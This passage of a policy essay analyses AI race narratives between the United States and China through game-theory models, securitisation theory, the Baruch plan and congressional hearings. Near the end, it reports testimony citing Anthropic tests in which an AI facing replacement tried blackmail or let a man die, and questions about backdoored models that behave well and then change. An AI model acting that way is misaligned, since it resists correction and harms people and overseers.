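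Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which the decision to build superintelligence depends on beliefs about China. The United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A state concerned with its own survival would build it, but if it put the chance of China building one at only 5%, it would not. A scenario could raise that estimate from 5% to 20% without saying anything false about the technology.

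Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) set out a more neutral model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation report. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that builds AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which covers the harm from misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

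Accelerating against a slower rival is then worth an extra (0.5 − x)(A − B), the improvement in a country's chance of winning multiplied by the value of winning. If this gain is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, the game is an assurance game, and restraint is the better choice when the probability that the rival restrains itself is greater than the gain divided by c.

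Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is one quarter, which makes the gain 2. If c is 1, both countries accelerate. If c is 3, each holds back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the other will, as in the first example above. If c is 14, that threshold falls to one-seventh. So despite the report's title, Abraham and colleagues' model allows for the game that Katzke and Futerman describe. Two other models give similar results. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage, and finds that adding accumulating existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

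The other, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), sets the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, both fairly sure how it would go, its formulas imply that both race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. Above that, a mutual pause can hold if they trust each other, and above about 8.9 each would pause even if the other raced. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers these figures to about 0.8 and 2.2. A scenario that makes superintelligence seem certain can therefore encourage racing even if it does not mention China.

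The expected date of AGI matters too. Abraham and colleagues also model a game in which countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose accelerating gives a country a net payoff of 1 when AGI arrives, but restraint earns it 0.25 more in each round before that. Restraint is then stable only if the chance of AGI arriving in any round is below 20%. Expecting AGI as early as 2027 would therefore push countries towards racing. If they feared the harm from accelerating more than they wanted the prize, expecting AGI early would favour restraint instead.

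### What would tell the models apart

Katzke and Futerman disagree with Abraham and colleagues mainly about whether the harm from racing, c, grows with the prize. Abraham and colleagues treat the two as independent, and list this among the limits of their model. Katzke and Futerman think that whatever makes superintelligence worth racing for also makes it dangerous. Suppose the gap between A and B doubles from 8 to 16, so that the gain from accelerating rises from 2 to 4. If c stays at 3, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If c rises to 9, it remains an assurance game, and the trust needed falls from 2/3 to 4/9.

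The better test of which game two countries are in is what a government does when it is confident that its rival is holding back. It races ahead in a prisoner's dilemma and holds back too in an assurance game. A race alone doesn't show which game it is, because both can end in one. Aschenbrenner expects the government to race ahead, so he considers a treaty unstable. If one country offered restraint that the other could verify, the other's response would show whether he is right. The offer would be more informative coming from the country in the lead, because a country that is behind has an obvious reason to want a pause.

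Without such an offer, the evidence has to come from the separate parts of the calculation. If stolen models and quick imitation keep a rival close behind, A is not much greater than B and there is less to gain from racing. Mateusz, a researcher writing for Convergence Analysis, doubts that the prize is as large as advocates of racing assume. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still could not impose the government it wanted. If an AI lead is equally limited, a race could end in a standoff like the nuclear one, with both sides worse off. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether AGI will change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive weapons in more hands. Wider access to such weapons would add to the shared harm without giving the winner much.

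Evidence on loss of control bears on c, but it matters only if leaders accept it. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the safety institutes that followed. Most of that evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and Rendall and colleagues find that the current Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. If Washington puts c near zero, it will think it is playing a prisoner's dilemma, whatever the real danger.

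### Whose scores are these?

In all these models a country makes one choice and has one set of scores, but in reality companies, agencies and politicians choose separately. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American party trying to keep the presidency plays its own game every four years, and what helps it win may harm the country later. The third danger in *The Manhattan Trap*, that a country's leaders gain unchecked power over it, raises the same problem. This would be a loss for the country, but its leaders might count it as a gain. If they decide whether to race, the danger makes racing more attractive.

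The scores are guesses. Nobody has measured how many times worse extinction is than victory, and the threshold for restraint varies a great deal between tables that describe the same kind of game. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the stag hunt with scores that make restraint the better choice only if p, the chance that the rival also holds back, is above 1/2. Officials who put p at 0.2 would race under those scores but hold back under Katzke and Futerman's.

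## Securitisation theory: how calling AI a national threat narrows the choices

In the game theory models, a government can always choose to hold back, but in practice some options are never considered. Officials who have accepted that their country's survival depends on leading in AI may never seriously discuss a treaty. A scenario could help persuade them of this without changing anyone's estimate of what China will do. Securitisation theory is an attempt to explain how issues come to be treated as matters of survival. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, of the Copenhagen School, set it out in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*.

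### How an issue becomes a question of survival

In their account, a person with authority, usually a political leader or senior official, declares that something will not survive unless the government takes exceptional measures. The thing to be protected, most often the state, is called the referent object. If the audience whose consent matters accepts the claim, the issue has been securitised. Measures that people would normally reject, such as secrecy, emergency spending or detention without trial, then become acceptable. Securitisation "takes politics beyond the established rules of the game", according to a line from the book quoted in E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse*.

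An essayist like Aschenbrenner lacks the authority to make AI a national security issue. He could supply words and arguments, but a president or Congress would have to take them up, and others would have to agree.

Gideon Futerman, in *Against Aschenbrenner*, illustrates the theory with a coal power plant near a border. Its smoke kills ten people a year in the neighbouring country, whose government would never think of bombing the plant. If a missile from the same place killed five people, the government would consider bombing the launch site. Futerman concludes that people construct security threats rather than simply finding them. The example doesn't quite support that conclusion, because a missile, unlike smoke, is also evidence of hostile intent. But governments clearly don't rank threats by the number of deaths.

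A threat can be securitised even if it is real, whereas a self-fulfilling prophecy starts from a false belief. Even if China is racing for superintelligence, treating the race as a national emergency could be a mistake if doing so ruled out the best responses. This criticism of race scenarios therefore doesn't depend on what Beijing intends.

### Humanity or the nation

Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and Security Constellations*, extended the theory to threats on a larger scale than the state. The Copenhagen School had mostly studied states and similar groups, which easily come to see each other as threats. It is harder to find an audience for a threat to everyone. In the AI debate, macrosecuritisation usually means presenting something as a threat to all humanity.

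The political scientist Nathan Sears wrote his doctoral thesis on why macrosecuritisation, the attempt to treat something as a threat to all humanity, so often fails. According to its abstract, reprinted in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, no world body can act on humanity's behalf, so the great powers determine whether such a threat gets an adequate response. If their leaders see a technology as a threat to humanity, they have a reason to restrain themselves together, but if they see a rival's acquiring it as a threat to the nation, they have a reason to get it first. Sears found that macrosecuritisation fails when "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

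Sears names three conditions that influence which account prevails: how stable the balance of power is, what domestic groups want and how much power they have over the relevant audience, and what leaders believe about the threat. His main cases are atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, biological weapons from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. Futerman, drawing on Sears's wider list, counts the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear non-proliferation and biological weapons as at least partial successes.

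The biological weapons ban is an ambiguous case because it served both humanity's interest and the American national interest. President Nixon gave up the American programme in 1969, and the treaty banning such weapons followed in 1972. But American officials had also concluded that these weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that cheap ones would mostly help weaker enemies. Lewis-Jones (2025) argues in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* that the security of humanity will prevail only if states come to see it as part of their own national security. If so, the two framings do not always conflict, and advocates of an AI treaty might do best to argue for it in terms of national security.

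### The plan to control the bomb

Sears's first case is the one writers on AI mention most. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, hoping to prevent an arms race, but they refused. After Hiroshima, many leading scientists and some politicians called for international control of atomic energy or even a world government, and in January 1946 the United Nations set up a commission to work on international control.

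The American proposal began as a report by a group under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power agency. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the bomb, did much of the thinking. The group did not trust inspection alone, because a country could run a legal reactor and secretly divert the material. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any country caught running such a plant would be breaking the rules, whatever purpose it claimed, and the others would have time to react.

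Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it harder for Moscow to accept. Violators would be punished, and no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. In June 1946, five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with countries first banning the bomb and destroying existing stocks, then settling the details of control. The commission approved the American plan in December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

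Sears argues that the view of the danger as a threat to the nation had won out over the view of it as a threat to humanity. Truman's letter to Baruch is good evidence for this. He wrote that the country should not throw away its gun until it was sure that nobody else could arm against it. Matthew Rendall judges in *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* that Truman was only half persuaded of the need for control. That suggests a different argument might have moved him.

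The evidence from Moscow supports a different explanation. Stalin seems never to have considered international control, according to Rendall, and he ordered a crash programme within two weeks of Hiroshima. The two governments also faced a problem that different language would not have solved. Only the United States had the bomb, so whichever side gave way first would be exposed until the other followed. Futerman himself names this as a main reason the plan failed. A more generous American offer would have tested Soviet intentions better, but it's doubtful that it would have succeeded.

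### Futerman's case against "Situational Awareness"

Futerman published his essay in July 2024, about six weeks after Aschenbrenner's. He begins by claiming that "Situational Awareness" is performative, meaning that it helps create the situation it appears to describe. Aschenbrenner presents AI as a matter of national security, and a government that believed him would make it one. Futerman counts 31 mentions of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of the seven uses of "existential", three refer to a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to everyone.

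These counts measure what Aschenbrenner emphasised but give little evidence of his effect on readers. Some early readers did react as Futerman feared. One commenter under the essay, who accepted many of Aschenbrenner's forecasts, thought he had written it to "meme a narrative into existence". Another replied that Aschenbrenner was making factual claims, and that anyone who thought them false should say why. Both commenters can be right, since an essay can make factual claims and also be meant to promote a narrative.

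Futerman argues that experts can influence which of the two framings prevails. Scientists had some success persuading governments to treat the ozone hole and nuclear winter as dangers to everyone. The physicists of the 1940s failed, partly because they organised only after the Manhattan Project, when they had already lost much of their influence. People worried about AI have more money and better access. In 2024, for example, Jason Matheny ran RAND and Paul Christiano worked at the US AI Safety Institute. Aschenbrenner had compared his own circle to the physicists Szilard, Oppenheimer and Teller. Futerman finds the comparison revealing because Szilard and Oppenheimer came to regret their part in the bomb, and Teller later helped spread false beliefs about Soviet weapons.

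There is a little direct evidence that essays can do this. A commenter wrote that "Situational Awareness" had shifted them strongly towards the national security path, and that Futerman's reply had left them "a little chastened". But the commenter was a reader of a forum about doing good, not an official. Futerman concedes it was unclear how seriously anyone outside the AI safety community took Aschenbrenner.

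Futerman finally argues that the national framing closes off choices. Once leaders believe that survival depends on supremacy, they see a moratorium as surrender and safety rules as a distraction. They start making decisions in private, and scientists and the public have less say. An international project becomes hard to imagine because each side has come to see the other as the danger.

This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to build a long lead and then use part of it for safety work. Officials would have to treat AI as a national emergency to get the lead, then stop doing so to use it for safety. Futerman points out that the Manhattan Project continued after the German bomb project had failed. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany would not have a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project for that reason, but almost everyone else stayed. A government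 that believed it was ahead of China might find it just as hard to slow down.

He also thinks a moratorium would be easier than Aschenbrenner allows. If superintelligence requires a huge government project, a country that never declares an emergency may never build it, and giving it up would save a great deal of money. Private companies have since paid for very large computing clusters without such a project, so this argument looks weaker than it did in 2024. His comparison with the bomb is better, because one side already had the weapon in 1946, while neither the United States nor China yet has superintelligence, so neither would have to disarm first. That advantage shrinks as one country's models pull ahead. He adds that diplomats drafted and negotiated the Baruch plan in about a year, but the negotiations failed, so they are poor evidence that a successful agreement could be as quick.

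### Incentives and unstable agreements

In reply, the researcher Stephen Clare objected that Futerman treats the choice as one between narratives and leaves out incentives. Aschenbrenner had considered a treaty and rejected it because he expected cheating. The history of the biological weapons treaty supports that concern, because the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme. Clare also thought Aschenbrenner had made clear that he valued an American lead as a way of protecting everyone's future.

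Futerman admitted that he had missed Aschenbrenner's paragraph on treaties, but answered that the claim of instability depends on a particular view of how states behave. If states mainly want security rather than dominance, a balance in which nobody builds superintelligence could hold, because each state would fear how others would respond if it broke the balance. On motives, he replied that treating AI as a national emergency for humanity's sake would have the same effects as doing so for America's.

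Charlie Harrison wrote that rhetoric might contribute to securitisation, but that military and economic incentives could matter as much or more. The record since 2017 gives him some support. In *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, he and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications and a selection of policy documents. They trace the phrase "AI cold war" to a *Wired* article of October 2018 and conclude that the narrative grew largely out of officials and commentators treating AI as vital to national security. Both countries' armed forces were already investing in the technology. Aschenbrenner joined a process that had been under way for years, so he could at most have sped it up or extended it from AI in general to superintelligence.

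Futerman's strongest answer is that even if Clare is right and any treaty limiting superintelligence would collapse, it does not follow that governments should treat AI as a national emergency. They always had other options, which Aschenbrenner never ruled out. They could regulate AI through ordinary politics, as they do most technologies, with safety tests, technical standards and legal duties on companies. They could manage it as a long-term risk that calls for precaution and has no enemy to defeat. Or they could accept that it threatens everyone and act on that separately, without a treaty. Better security at the laboratories, which Aschenbrenner also wants, fits within ordinary politics.

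Clare agreed that Aschenbrenner was far too dismissive of cooperation, but he wanted an argument that the national framing was worse overall than the alternatives, which are also dangerous. An international regime might spread the technology or help an authoritarian government entrench itself. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) raise a related worry that Sears presents security as largely positive. Emergency powers can be dangerous even when a government claims them on behalf of humanity. Futerman answers Clare with the historical cases, which he calls limited but significant. They suggest that national rivalry is bad for agreements, but they can't show how ordinary regulation would have performed, since nobody tried it on the bomb.

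### Why the bomb stayed

In *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (*European Journal of International Relations*, 2026), Rendall asks why dangerous technology stays in use after people have recognised the danger. He builds on Sears but gives the choice of framing a smaller role.

The first part of his explanation is the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can still control it but don't agree on whether they need to. By the time they agree, armies, industries and alliances depend on it, and giving it up is hard. In 1945 people disagreed about whether atomic bombs threatened humanity. Hydrogen bombs and missiles later made the threat plain, but by then both superpowers relied on nuclear deterrence.

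The second part is that nuclear weapons seem to make major wars rarer, but would make such a war much worse if deterrence ever failed. People alive today get most of the benefit, while much of the risk falls on later generations and other countries. Each generation faces the same trade-off and has the same reason to accept it. Surveys found that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. According to a 1986 study by Howard Schuman and colleagues, which Rendall quotes, this was because people thought of nuclear war as something for the distant future and believed they could do nothing about it.

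If Rendall is right, leaders would have to be persuaded that superintelligence threatens everyone before governments and companies depend on the technology. Leaders came to accept that nuclear war threatened everyone, but they kept the weapons. A text that hurries officials into a race therefore does harm by shortening the time left to persuade them, even if they later change their minds. *AI 2027* might help in one respect, since a story with dates a few years away makes the danger feel less distant. But readers who conclude from it that the race is unstoppable have Schuman's second reason for doing nothing.

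Rendall is cautious about extending the lesson to AI. Many researchers think people have to get through the danger of superintelligence only once, because a safe system would then protect them. He doubts this, because making AI safe could be long and untidy, and a solution might not last. If so, each further step could look like a reasonable gamble to whoever takes it, as each decade of deterrence has.

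### Explaining and predicting

Securitisation theory is much easier to apply to the past than to the future. The main evidence that an audience accepted a claim is usually that exceptional measures followed, so a researcher who knows the outcome can nearly always find a speech that seems to explain it. In *‘Securitization’ revisited*, Thierry Balzacq, Sarah Léonard and Jan Ruzicka say the lack of clear criteria for when securitisation has happened is a significant problem. Ruzicka has also criticised the field for studying successes almost exclusively. *Simultaneous Success and Failure* (2022) describes an exception, in which British efforts to present asylum seekers as a threat largely failed in Scotland. Without many more such cases, researchers can't estimate how often alarming claims fail.

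Sears's thesis is about failures, which helps, but his definition of failure is a problem. He defines macrosecuritisation as failing when states do not respond well enough to reduce the danger. Futerman at first used this to argue that a national framing must by definition make the danger harder to deal with. When a reader objected that a definition cannot establish a fact about the world, Futerman agreed that he had put it badly and called the definition slippery. He conceded that states might act effectively without ever having accepted that humanity was at stake.

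The three conditions in the thesis are also hard to turn into a forecast. An unstable balance of power, influential hawks and fearful leaders all favour the national framing, but Sears's abstract gives no rule for cases where some of the conditions hold and others don't. In a better test, researchers would list beforehand the measures that would count as exceptional for AI, such as a government takeover of private laboratories or a ban on publishing research, and name the audience that would have to agree. Then they would check whether officials adopted the language of survival before they dropped proposals for restraint. If officials began talking about survival only afterwards, Harrison's explanation would look better than Futerman's.

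## Race scenarios in congressional testimony and official documents

Officials who took their view of China from a race scenario would probably leave some trace of it in interviews, testimony or policy papers. The most convincing trace is the scenario's name, though even that proves only that somebody knew the text. The next best is a detail that few people would think of without having read the scenario, such as Chinese spies copying a model's weights in early 2027, or a two-year American lead with six months set aside for safety. A bare claim that America must win an AI race against China is hardly any evidence, because people in Washington talked that way long before Aschenbrenner published.

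### The vice president who read *AI 2027*

The clearest sign that a race scenario reached a senior official comes from JD Vance. In May 2025, less than two months after *AI 2027* appeared, he told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", without naming it. He said he had not listened to the podcast, on which Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo. The blogger thezvi, who reproduces the passages about AI in *AI #117*, took the paper to be *AI 2027*. Axios' *First look* (2026) later reported without qualification that Vance had read it.

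He doesn't seem to have believed the forecast in *AI 2027*, in which AI systems take over AI research within two years. He expected "a relatively slow pace of change" and compared AI to the cash machine, which had not put bank tellers out of work. He thought truck drivers would get more sleep and better wages. His greatest worry was that lonely teenagers would become attached to chatbots.

Vance mentioned *AI 2027* straight after listing military and security dangers. He said people might wake up in a world without cybersecurity, where no bank account was safe and AI had disrupted communications in space. These are standard worries for anyone who receives defence briefings, and none is peculiar to *AI 2027*, though Vance may have associated them with the scenario.

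Critics and defenders of *AI 2027* have drawn opposite lessons from Vance's answer, "I don't know," when Douthat asked him about a pause. Vance feared that Americans who stopped alone might find themselves "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Neither ending of *AI 2027* has that outcome, but OpenBrain's leaders argue in the story that a pause would hand the future to China, and following their advice gets everyone killed. If Vance took the argument from the scenario, he took the one that the plot was meant to discredit. He could easily have thought of it without a scenario, and Douthat had just brought up the "arms race component."

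At the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, Vance said that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. By May he was treating a pause as an open question. This looks like a small move away from racing, although the first statement came in a speech to foreign governments and the second in a conversation with a sympathetic columnist.

Vance explained his doubt by asking whether China would stop too, which is the question that matters to a government in an assurance game. He did not say that the United States should race regardless of what China did. thezvi read the answer as an opening bid, meaning that Vance might accept a pause if it was necessary and China joined in. Vance didn't go that far, but nothing he said ruled it out.

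According to the same post, Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter, had read *Situational Awareness*. She held no government position in 2025, so this is evidence of the essay's wide readership but not much evidence of its influence on policy.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

The official document closest to Aschenbrenner's programme is the *2024 Report to Congress* of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China. All 12 commissioners approved the report, which went to Congress on 19 November 2024, before *AI 2027* was published. The first of its 32 recommendations is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to racing to AGI.

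The commissioners asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. They also asked for the defence secretary to give goods needed for AI a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

The report was current to 11 October 2024, about four months after Aschenbrenner published, so the commissioners had time to read him. His ideas overlap with the report's. He predicted a government AGI project, wanted the United States to win, and compared his own circle to the physicists who built the bomb. But the recommendation contains nothing about stopping Chinese spies from stealing from the labs or using part of a lead for safety, the ideas that distinguish his plan.

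The commission's definition of AGI doesn't look borrowed from a specialist either. It requires systems to be "as good as or better than" humans in every kind of thinking, and also to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled people would meet the first requirement but not the second, so Congress could not use the definition to tell when the project had succeeded.

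The recommendation cites no source and doesn't claim that China is trying to build AGI. Critics who searched the nearly 800-page report found AGI mentioned only where the commission recommends racing to it. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who advised the chief executive of the defence contractor Palantir, nevertheless told Reuters that China "is racing towards AGI". He stated as fact a belief that critics blame the scenarios for spreading, and the evidence in the commission's report didn't support it. Aschenbrenner had been more careful, writing that China was not yet in the race and that Americans should prepare for it to join.

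The report's chapter on technology, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), offers a different route to the recommendation. It describes a long competition over several technologies in which the leading country will tip the balance of power its way, particularly where being first brings a lasting advantage. Someone who already believes this needs only to hear that AGI is possible to want their country to build it first, with no scenario to explain why.

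Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, explained it to Axios after the Chinese company DeepSeek had surprised Washington with its models. He had told his colleagues to assume that China could be further ahead than they thought at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to tell them so. This resembles Aschenbrenner's advice to plan for an all-out Chinese effort, and it has the same weakness. If a lack of evidence is itself a reason to hurry, no intelligence report could ever justify slowing down. The recommendation also shares Aschenbrenner's goal, but no link to his essay can be shown. Defence planners commonly prepare for the worst case, and Kuiken did not say where he got the idea.

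Axios also asked about the danger of people losing control of AGI. Kuiken answered that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one, and that the country would have to confront the risks along the way. His preference doesn't address loss of control, since an AI that nobody controls doesn't serve the government that built it. Aschenbrenner wanted the lead largely to gain time to solve this problem. Kuiken's fellow commissioner Randall Schriver said he would worry more if Americans were "complacent and asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

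*Two Loops*, a March 2026 paper by the USCC's researchers, describes Chinese strategy quite differently. It repeats the 2024 definition of AGI in a glossary, but it is mainly about how China gives AI models away and uses them in factories. The factories produce data that improve the next models, and because the models need less computing power, American controls on chips may not stop this. A country following that strategy gains a little with each factory, so it isn't obviously in a race with a finish line, and a crash programme to reach AGI would not counter its strategy.

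### Talk of a race and nothing more

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*. In the introduction, Trump's advisers say the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, which they compare to the space race. They write that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. This is a contest over market share, in which second place is still valuable, whereas in *Situational Awareness* the country that comes second could stay behind permanently.

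Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and one of the plan's architects, defended it before a House committee on 14 January 2026. According to Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, Democrats attacked him over the administration's campaign against AI regulation by American states and foreign governments. At the hearing, as in much of Washington, the race served as an argument in a dispute about regulation that has little to do with superintelligence.

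The same language appeared on 8 May 2025, five weeks after *AI 2027* was published, at a Senate hearing titled "Winning the AI Race: Strengthening US Capabilities in Computing and Innovation" (Lima-Strong 2025, in *Transcript*). Witnesses from OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave wanted lawmakers to keep regulation light. The companies had an obvious interest in such language regardless of the scenario, so the timing alone doesn't establish a connection.

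House members had other material about what AI could do. At an Oversight Committee hearing on 17 September 2025, Representative Eric Burlison entered a Google article into the record, according to the index to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025). The article describes AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that designs algorithms. AI that improves the methods behind AI is the first step in both Aschenbrenner's forecast and *AI 2027*, but members of Congress could learn about it from a company that was developing it.

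Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, appeared before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026, on the same day that Kratsios testified. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, Pottinger (2026) opens by asking members to imagine that they were debating whether to sell China the engines that make American submarines quiet, or a prototype of the newest American fighter. They would laugh, he wrote, yet the administration had just allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 AI chips. The comparison is designed to make that decision look absurd. It has no dates, plot or superintelligence, and he names no scenario.

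The rest of Pottinger's testimony also conflicts with the scenarios' picture of a close race. He argued that the United States had a large and growing lead, and that this was a reason not to export the chips. He quoted Lin Junyang, a leading AI scientist at the Chinese company Alibaba, who saw at most a 20% chance that the world's best AI company would be Chinese within five years. He also cited an estimate that the best American chips, already five times as powerful as Huawei's, would be 17 times as powerful by 2027. In *AI 2027*, China is only two months behind, and fear of losing the lead explains why people take risks.

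Pottinger welcomed the heavy Chinese spending on competition that critics of race scenarios fear. He compared the moment to the 1980s, when American research on missile defence rattled the Soviet leadership. If China's rulers wanted to spend hundreds of billions of dollars to stay in second place, he wrote, "they should be our guest". He expected the effort to exhaust China, so the security dilemma gave him no reason to avoid provoking it. He took this idea from the Cold War, and a peaceful ending to *AI 2027* would not have changed his view.

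Pottinger also worried about a self-fulfilling prophecy, but one of American defeat. He said the most dangerous myth of all was that China's momentum is unstoppable and that America should accept its decline. Two months earlier Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said that China was going to win, then revised the remark to say that it was "nanoseconds" behind. If officials believed Huang's first remark, they might stop guarding the lead, and it could come true. On this view, only scenarios in which China wins are dangerous, whereas critics of the race narrative also object to those in which it loses.

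### The House China committee in June 2025

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on 25 June 2025, less than three months after *AI 2027* was published. Members and witnesses talked for an hour and 40 minutes about superintelligence, AI that designs its own successors, and what might happen by 2027, so this was the hearing most likely to mention the scenarios. Yet nobody says "AI 2027" or "Situational Awareness" aloud in the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

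The only story anyone showed was a Hollywood film clip that Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, introduced as from *The Matrix*. In it, the last humans fight a rogue AI army. Krishnamoorthi called this a "nightmare scenario" that should wake Congress up.

Members of both parties used plenty of race language. The chairman, John Moolenaar, spoke of a new Cold War and of "the space race of the 21st century", a comparison he said many people had made. Zach Nunn, a Republican, called AI the Manhattan Project of his generation. Seth Moulton, a Democrat, recalled warning of a "new AI arms race" in the *Boston Globe* two years earlier, before any of the three texts existed.

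Ritchie Torres, another Democrat, came closest to Aschenbrenner. He wanted the country to pursue AI "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project", and said that the first to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century and set the rules for everyone else. Aschenbrenner makes the same claim, but Torres could have taken the Manhattan Project comparison from the commission, which had called for such a project seven months earlier. He also reminded the committee that America had raced Nazi Germany to the bomb, but did not mention that Germany was nowhere near building one.

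Two ideas in the hearing match the scenarios quite closely. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, about the date in the title of *AI 2027*. He had recommended that scenario in April in his newsletter, *Import AI*, but he gave the date as his company's own forecast, so he may not have taken it from *AI 2027*. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, asked about AI systems that would soon conduct their own research and development. That mechanism drives the intelligence explosion in both texts, but the idea dates from the 1960s, and Clark's company and its rivals were discussing it openly.

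The speakers made stronger claims about China than the scenarios did. Krishnamoorthi said that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI". In *AI 2027* the Chinese leader makes no such push until mid-2026, and Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that the Party had not yet grasped the importance of AGI. Mark Beall, who had worked on AI at the Pentagon and now represented the AI Policy Network, was certain that it had. His evidence was that he had seen *The Master Algorithm*, a popular book on machine learning, on the shelf behind Xi Jinping during a New Year's speech in 2018. This is weak evidence for any claim about superintelligence, and the belief can't have come from either scenario, since both contradict it.

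Thomas Mahnken, president of the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank, suspected that nobody in China was having a similar conversation about AI's risks. *AI 2027* again portrays Beijing more favourably, as its Chinese safety researchers alarm their leader enough to make him seek a pause.

Mahnken also gave the hearing's only account of how AI might lead to war. It depends on Chinese overconfidence about Taiwan and, unlike the scenarios' account, requires neither superintelligence nor a race. He thought that Chinese commanders treat war as a science and might trust an algorithm to find the perfect plan. Nunn had just said that a Chinese system could produce 10,000 battle plans in under a minute. Mahnken feared that the Chinese would trust such a system when it was wrong, which could be a way to "not win a war but get into a war".

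Members of Congress used the race to argue for positions that they mostly held already, which casts doubt on how much any text could have changed their minds. Moolenaar used it to support his bill on tracking exported chips. Torres used it to defend tax credits for clean energy, pointing out that China had added eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2024. Krishnamoorthi wanted the government to stop deporting foreign researchers and to stop cutting science grants. Jill Tokuda objected to cuts at the agencies responsible for technical standards and cybersecurity, and Shontel Brown wanted more apprenticeships. Biggs's question about racism and schools applies here, because a belief in the race may have driven these proposals or merely given their sponsors a better argument.

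### Warnings heard as reasons to win

The danger that Kokotajlo and his co-authors stress most also came up repeatedly that morning, from members of both parties. Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude, facing replacement, tried to blackmail the engineer responsible. He also asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said such a hidden trigger was very hard to find, and that checking one model would take an Anthropic team a month. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn replied. Krishnamoorthi announced a bill to require that AGI follow human values and human laws.

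These questions came mostly from experiments that Anthropic had published in the previous weeks. In one test scenario, an AI chose to let a man die to avoid being replaced. The results reached Congress within days and raised the issue of losing control of AI independently of *AI 2027*.

Talk of a race did not prevent talk of an agreement, although securitisation theory might suggest that it would. Beall told the committee that there were two races. One was between America and China for commercial and military advantage, and he wanted America to win it. The other, towards superintelligence, was "humanity against time". He asked for a classified programme to measure the risk of losing control. If uncontrollable systems seemed close, he said, Washington should hold narrow talks with Beijing about limits that each side could verify. Moulton wanted something like a Geneva Convention for AI, but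 Mahnken replied that the world was very far from that.

But several members turned the warnings into reasons to go faster. Beall had said that the world could face a crisis if any nation developed superintelligence, particularly a hostile one such as China. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, restated this as a warning that losing the race could trigger a global crisis. "Okay. I get it. We have got to win," he said, and asked whether too much attention to safety might slow the country down. Mahnken answered "Absolutely." Clark said that he saw no conflict so far, and that safety helped to sell AI as airbags and seat belts had helped to sell cars.

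Moran asked what red line in automated research America could not allow the Chinese to cross. Beall answered that the danger begins when an AI system can build its own successors, without specifying whose system. Moran agreed that this was a critical red line and added that "we have to win this race". Moulton, who wanted international limits, said that it would be hard to regulate from behind, so America had to win first. Aschenbrenner draws the same conclusion about treaties.

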